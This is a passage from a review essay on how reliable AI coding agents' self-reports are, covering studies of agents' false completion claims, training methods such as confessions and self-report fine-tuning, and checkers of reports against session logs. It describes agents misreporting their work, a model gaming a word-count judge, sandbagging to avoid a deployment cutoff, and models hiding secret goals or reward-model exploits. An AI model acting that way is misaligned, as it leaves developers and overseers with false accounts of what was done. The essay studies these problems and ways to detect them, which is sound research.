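The largest of these surveys, by Tang and colleagues, covered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. Over a quarter of the sessions came from SWE-chat, so the survey isn't fully independent of the SWE-chat studies. The researchers used a language model to help find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of them. This percentage is a share of those episodes, not of all the agents' reports, and it excludes false claims that nobody noticed.

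In one session, a developer asked an agent to check item by item whether a task was complete and working. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed. The agent had given a false answer to a direct question, unlike most of the agents that Xu and colleagues questioned. But the session record contained the answers to Xu and colleagues' questions, whereas this agent would have had to try the feature to find out whether it worked.

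Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of all episodes to lost context, in which an agent failed to carry something forward from earlier in the conversation. This suggests that forgetting causes few of the problems that developers notice. The figure is less informative about self-reports, because the researchers could not determine the cause in about half of those cases.

The share of inaccurate self-reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, even as problems of all kinds became less frequent. Part of the rise may come from a shift towards command-line agents, since developers complained about inaccurate self-reports more often with those agents. The rise was not statistically significant when command-line sessions and code-editor sessions were analysed separately.

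### Would lost monitoring produce this pattern?

None of these studies was designed to test the argument from flow, so any conclusion about it is an inference. If agents lost track of themselves while working and could not recover what they had missed, they should do badly when asked about the work afterwards. They should also sometimes claim too much and sometimes too little, or say that they aren't sure.

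The results from Xu and colleagues count against forgetting as the explanation. The agents scored 93.6% on questions about work that their reports often described poorly. They may well have reread the record when asked, without having monitored the work as they did it. But if an agent can recover the facts by rereading, a lack of monitoring doesn't prevent it from reporting them accurately. Its reports fall short because it doesn't consult the record or doesn't pass on what it finds there.

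The difference between the agents' answers and what readers could recover was largest, at 47 points, just after the agents had written their fixes, and had fallen to 36 by the last stage. The defender might also argue from this that the agents may have been most absorbed while writing code. But the later instructions asked them to report test results and assess risks, which would make their reports fuller however absorbed they had been.

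It is harder to say how strongly the errors lean towards success, because most of these studies would have missed errors in the other direction. Yang and colleagues relied on complaints for their count of types, and Smyth and colleagues did not look for agents that had covered every file but said they had not. Wang and colleagues could have found reports that wrongly admitted failure but found none among 21, so the lean is probably real.

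Flow could also bias an agent's reports. Csikszentmihalyi wrote that people in flow usually conclude afterwards that their skills were adequate, so an absorbed agent might likewise assume that its work had gone well. If so, that assumption should be most common after long, smooth work. But in the file reviews, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Absorption is unlikely to explain claims about files an agent had never opened.

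A simpler explanation for the lean would be that training rewards agents for appearing to have finished. During training, a person or another model often grades an agent's work. If the grader sees only the final message, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that hides it, and training will then favour hiding gaps. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They note that OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also describe how agents could learn to overclaim even if graders were never fooled. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always finished them, "finish the work" and "say that the work is finished" would earn the same reward, so training could not teach the difference.

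Imitation may contribute too. Programmers who write "all tests pass" at the end of a job have usually run the tests, but a model that learned from such text could write the phrase because jobs often end that way, even if it hasn't run the tests. The agent's plausible but unchecked inference is enough to explain the database session.

A defender of the argument from flow can rightly object that these studies mostly test reports of actions and results, not of inner processes. An agent's accurate answers about which files it changed don't show that it can describe how it chose them. The objection limits what the studies can refute. But it also narrows the argument to reports of how an answer was computed, so the argument gives users no extra reason to distrust an agent's report of which tests it ran.

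Researchers could test the argument more directly by comparing agents' reports on fluent work with their reports on hesitant work. This would not require a new experiment, because the SWE-chat logs already record where an agent backtracked or ran checks.

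## Whether training and checking can make self-reports dependable

If fluent work suspended a model's self-monitoring, training it to write better reports afterwards should help little, because the model would have recorded little to report. Training should help more if the reports are unreliable because of poor incentives or a lack of practice.

This contrast is useful but inconclusive. A trained model might improve just by learning to reread its work more carefully. Training can also fail because researchers chose the wrong examples, even if the model has all the information it needs.

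### Confessions

In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a method they call confessions. After a model answers a user, a system message asks it to write a report on that answer. In this confession, the model lists what a good answer should have achieved, states whether its answer achieved each item, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the score for the original answer, so a model that cheated keeps its reward for cheating and earns another for admitting it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line that a model can use to turn itself in.

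A model could try to fool the confession judge too, but Barak and colleagues expect honesty to earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of getting a fake solution accepted. Faking it earns more reward on average than trying to solve the task. A false denial in the confession might also work half the time, but an honest admission will earn more if the judge accepts it more often than that. That should usually be easy, since the model can point to the line where it cheated.

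One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length, and the judge missed more and more of the errors as training went on. The same judge scored the model's confessions about its work, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Since the answers and confessions concerned the same work, a loss of self-monitoring can't explain why only the answers misled the judge. The model may have counted the words again when it had a reason to.

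A follow-up in January 2026 compared a newer model's confessions before and after training, on tasks unlike those in its training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to report that this had made its answer fail, and less likely to report being unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. The gain may therefore come as much from thoroughness as from honesty.

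Confessions seemed to get worse with training on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In borderline cases it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Confessions also failed more often when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. The agent that "repaired" a database without creating any tables had no sign that anything was wrong, so it would have had nothing to confess.

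The fixed format is another limit, because a model may answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem nobody asked about. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model either a confession or a reasoning trace. The monitor often did worse with the confession, though confessions helped in some tests. Many of these tests were about whether a hint had influenced an answer, which confessions are not designed to reveal.

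Giving a model a separate section for problems does not ensure that it will report them. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 synthetic logs in which an agent's database query had never returned. The model had to answer a question that depended on the missing data and add a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. In 71 cases, the record stated that nothing was unresolved. In a second run, the record mentioned the missing data only when the answer did too, so it added no information. When Rocchia asked directly whether any data was missing, the model answered yes every time. Inability to find the gap therefore does not explain the omissions, though the model had only read the logs and had not done the work in them.

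### Learning to admit mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a school-level question, correctly or incorrectly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. They call this self-report fine-tuning.

They then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when these cost far more, and told it not to reveal the goal. Afterwards they asked whether it had one. They scored the answers with

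*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the model's admissions that were true and *R* is the share of secret goals that it admitted. The trained model scored 0.98. The original model never admitted anything and scored 0. Further questions got the trained model to reveal between 28% and 100% of the details of its goal, depending on the task, compared with none for the original.

This is impressive generalisation from quiz questions, but the secret was in the model's instructions, which it could still read, so its admissions showed what it had been told to do, whether or not it had managed to do it. Training left the model just as likely to pursue the secret goal, and reduced how often it followed a developer's instructions over a conflicting user request from 72% to 61%.

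Li and colleagues also tried supplying the false answers themselves and training only the second step, the admission. Most of the benefit disappeared, and the model no longer revealed any details of its secret goals. The secret was in the text throughout, so missing information can't be the reason, even though the result looks like what the argument from flow predicts. A likelier explanation is that GPT-4.1 was already honest about quiz answers, so this training had no dishonesty to correct. Learning to give false answers made the model less honest about them, which training the admission could then correct.

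Another variant used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to "admit" errors according to the answer key mostly failed to make it honest about its secret goals. Training it to say what it believed about its answers, even though those beliefs were mistaken, worked much better. Self-report training of this kind seems to teach a model to say what it already believes, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

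### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

A model may need training to explain why it gave an answer, but that training could also change the behaviour it is being taught to explain. The model might then keep giving explanations that fit only how it behaved before the training.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. In one task, Qwen3 8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, then said how its answer would change without the hint. The researchers worked out the correct explanations by removing the hint and running the original model again. They kept these targets fixed and trained the model to reduce

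loss = −log *p*(*e* | *q*) + *λD*

Here *p*(*e* | *q*) is the probability that the model gives the target explanation *e* to the question *q*, *D* measures how much its ordinary answers differ from the original model's, and *λ* sets how strongly training discourages this difference.

The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat. When the fixed target no longer matched its behaviour, its explanation followed its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about moral judgements and 63% in one about refusing requests. The effect vanished when *λ* was zero and behaviour drifted further. Targets from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, also worked, though accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

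The researchers also trained the model to answer nonsense questions without teaching it to explain those answers, and it still explained them correctly about 90% of the time. When they changed its activations in ways that altered its answers, its explanations tended to change too, which suggests that the explanations were grounded in the processing that produced the answers.

So training can improve a model's reports about what influenced it. But each model learned only one task, and the question always named the possible influence. Someone reading an agent's work report usually doesn't know which influence to ask about.

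### Teaching small models to locate a disturbance

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained small models to report on their activations. They first found a flaw in the usual test for such models. Injecting a concept into Llama 3.1 8B made it more likely to say yes when asked whether it detected an injected thought, but the increase was just as large when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater.

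They therefore injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. They trained each model on examples made from its own disturbed activations, then tested it on new concepts:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The accuracy figures are averages over many layers and injection strengths. At the best settings, the two larger models were already right every time before training.

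Hahami and colleagues say the skill carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger, because Llama 1B's score on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so this is weak evidence that the model learned anything general. They also didn't test whether the training helps with states that arise in ordinary work, which are the ones a user would care about.

### Does a trained model know more than an outsider?

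*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares a model's trained self-reports with reports about it from other models given the same training. The researchers gave Qwen3.6 27B a second role, the "observer", which answers questions about what the model did or would do. They rewarded the observer only for accuracy, checking its answers against the model's actual behaviour.

They then tested it on new problems, such as whether the model had changed a moral judgement to please a user or had falsely claimed to run code. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5:

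| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Model trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Ordinary follow-up question | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row suggests that the observer used something the training examples alone don't provide. But those two models did worse than an outside model with no such training, so they may have learned poorly from the data. The study covered one model and only yes-or-no questions.

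Training the observer also raised the ordinary model's score on follow-up questions from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers can't tell whether the model became better at reporting or started behaving in ways that are easier to report.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, ran a harder test on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented quirks in its reward system, for example by mentioning countries' populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. They trained a small set of extra weights, switched on only after the model has answered, to act as a reviewer. None of the reviewer's training examples involved the invented quirks. The reviewer judged 96% of answers correctly, compared with 72% for the original Llama, which had not learned the quirks or been trained as a reviewer.

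The reviewer may have recognised habits stored in its weights, as a person might recognise their own style in an old letter, rather than remembered writing the answers. When Dietz and colleagues let it use the exact activations the model had computed for the original answer, its accuracy was lower, at 85 to 87%.

Training generally improves self-reports more than we would expect if models lacked the information they needed. But in several of these experiments that information was in the text, and none tested whether training improved reports on fluent work less than reports on hesitant work.

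### An admission can be false too

Models sometimes admit to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted quirk described specific goals about maximising engagement and data, and the details depended largely on the question.

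Suppose one model in twenty has a bad trait and always admits it, while the others falsely admit it 20% of the time. Only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 21%, of admissions would be true. A method that rewards admissions therefore has to count false admissions as well as false denials.

### Checking a report against the log

An outside check doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. Yang and colleagues, who found false or unsupported claims in over a third of work reports, built a checker called FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra. It works as follows:

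1. It takes the complete report and the record of the session up to that point, but nothing that happened afterwards.
2. It picks out the claims that the record could confirm or contradict.
3. It compares each claim with the record, looking for the kinds of error found in earlier reports, such as a test result credited to the wrong version of a file.
4. It labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the evidence and its reasons.

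As a baseline, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They compared both methods with human judgements of 2,356 claims:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the *F*₁ scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. In one case, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but users had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the discrepancy, which the baseline missed. FaithDetector could also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, although that installation normally creates it.

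The checker still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. The test also excluded claims that the human judges could not settle. In Yang and colleagues' earlier collection of 395 disputed claims, the records held too little information to classify 56.

This kind of checker also checks only the claims in a report, so it would pass a report that makes few claims and omits a serious problem. Agents rewarded in training only for avoiding false claims could learn to report less. They could also learn to write false claims that the checker misses, as Yang and colleagues warn.

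Reports would be easier to check if they included their evidence. One agent wrote "All clean" after running a tool that looks for faults in code, but the only output it had kept was a line showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. If the report had included that line, a reader could have confirmed that the tool had run, but could not have told whether it had found any faults.

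### Matching the check to the claim

Very different computations can produce the same log, just as the school method and Claude's parallel paths both give 95 for 36 plus 59. So even a perfect log can settle what an agent did but not how it computed its decisions, let alone what the work was like. An auditor would need different evidence for each kind of self-report:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
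| What the agent did: "I ran the full test suite" | A complete log that the agent cannot edit, showing which version of the files it tested |
| How well it went: "The bug is gone" | Tests of the delivered version under all the conditions the claim covers, including some that the agent did not choose |
| Why it did it: "I looked there first because only the last day's sales were missing" | Repeated runs with and without the supposed reason |
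| How it computed something: "I carried the 1" | A trace of the activations, and interventions showing that the steps described affect the answer |
| What it was like: "I was completely absorbed" | Evidence that the model has experiences and that they cause its reports of them |

One rerun is not enough to check an agent's stated reason, because a model's output is partly random. If the agent opened the same file first in 18 of 20 runs with the clue and 6 of 20 without it, the clue probably mattered. That would make the agent's explanation faithful but would not show that it was grounded, since the agent might have given the same explanation whatever had caused its choice.

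Nobody can do this for every work report, but an auditor could test a sample of a model's explanations on similar tasks and, if those proved accurate, rely on others of the same kind. The sample should include cases where the obvious explanation is wrong, because otherwise a model could pass by giving the reasons any programmer would guess. The auditor would also need to repeat the test after each update to the model, since Guo and colleagues found that explanations change to match changed behaviour only under some conditions.

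Researchers cannot draw such a sample for claims about what the work was like. All the training methods described here require a way to tell better reports from worse ones, and nobody has a way to do that for reports of a model's experiences.
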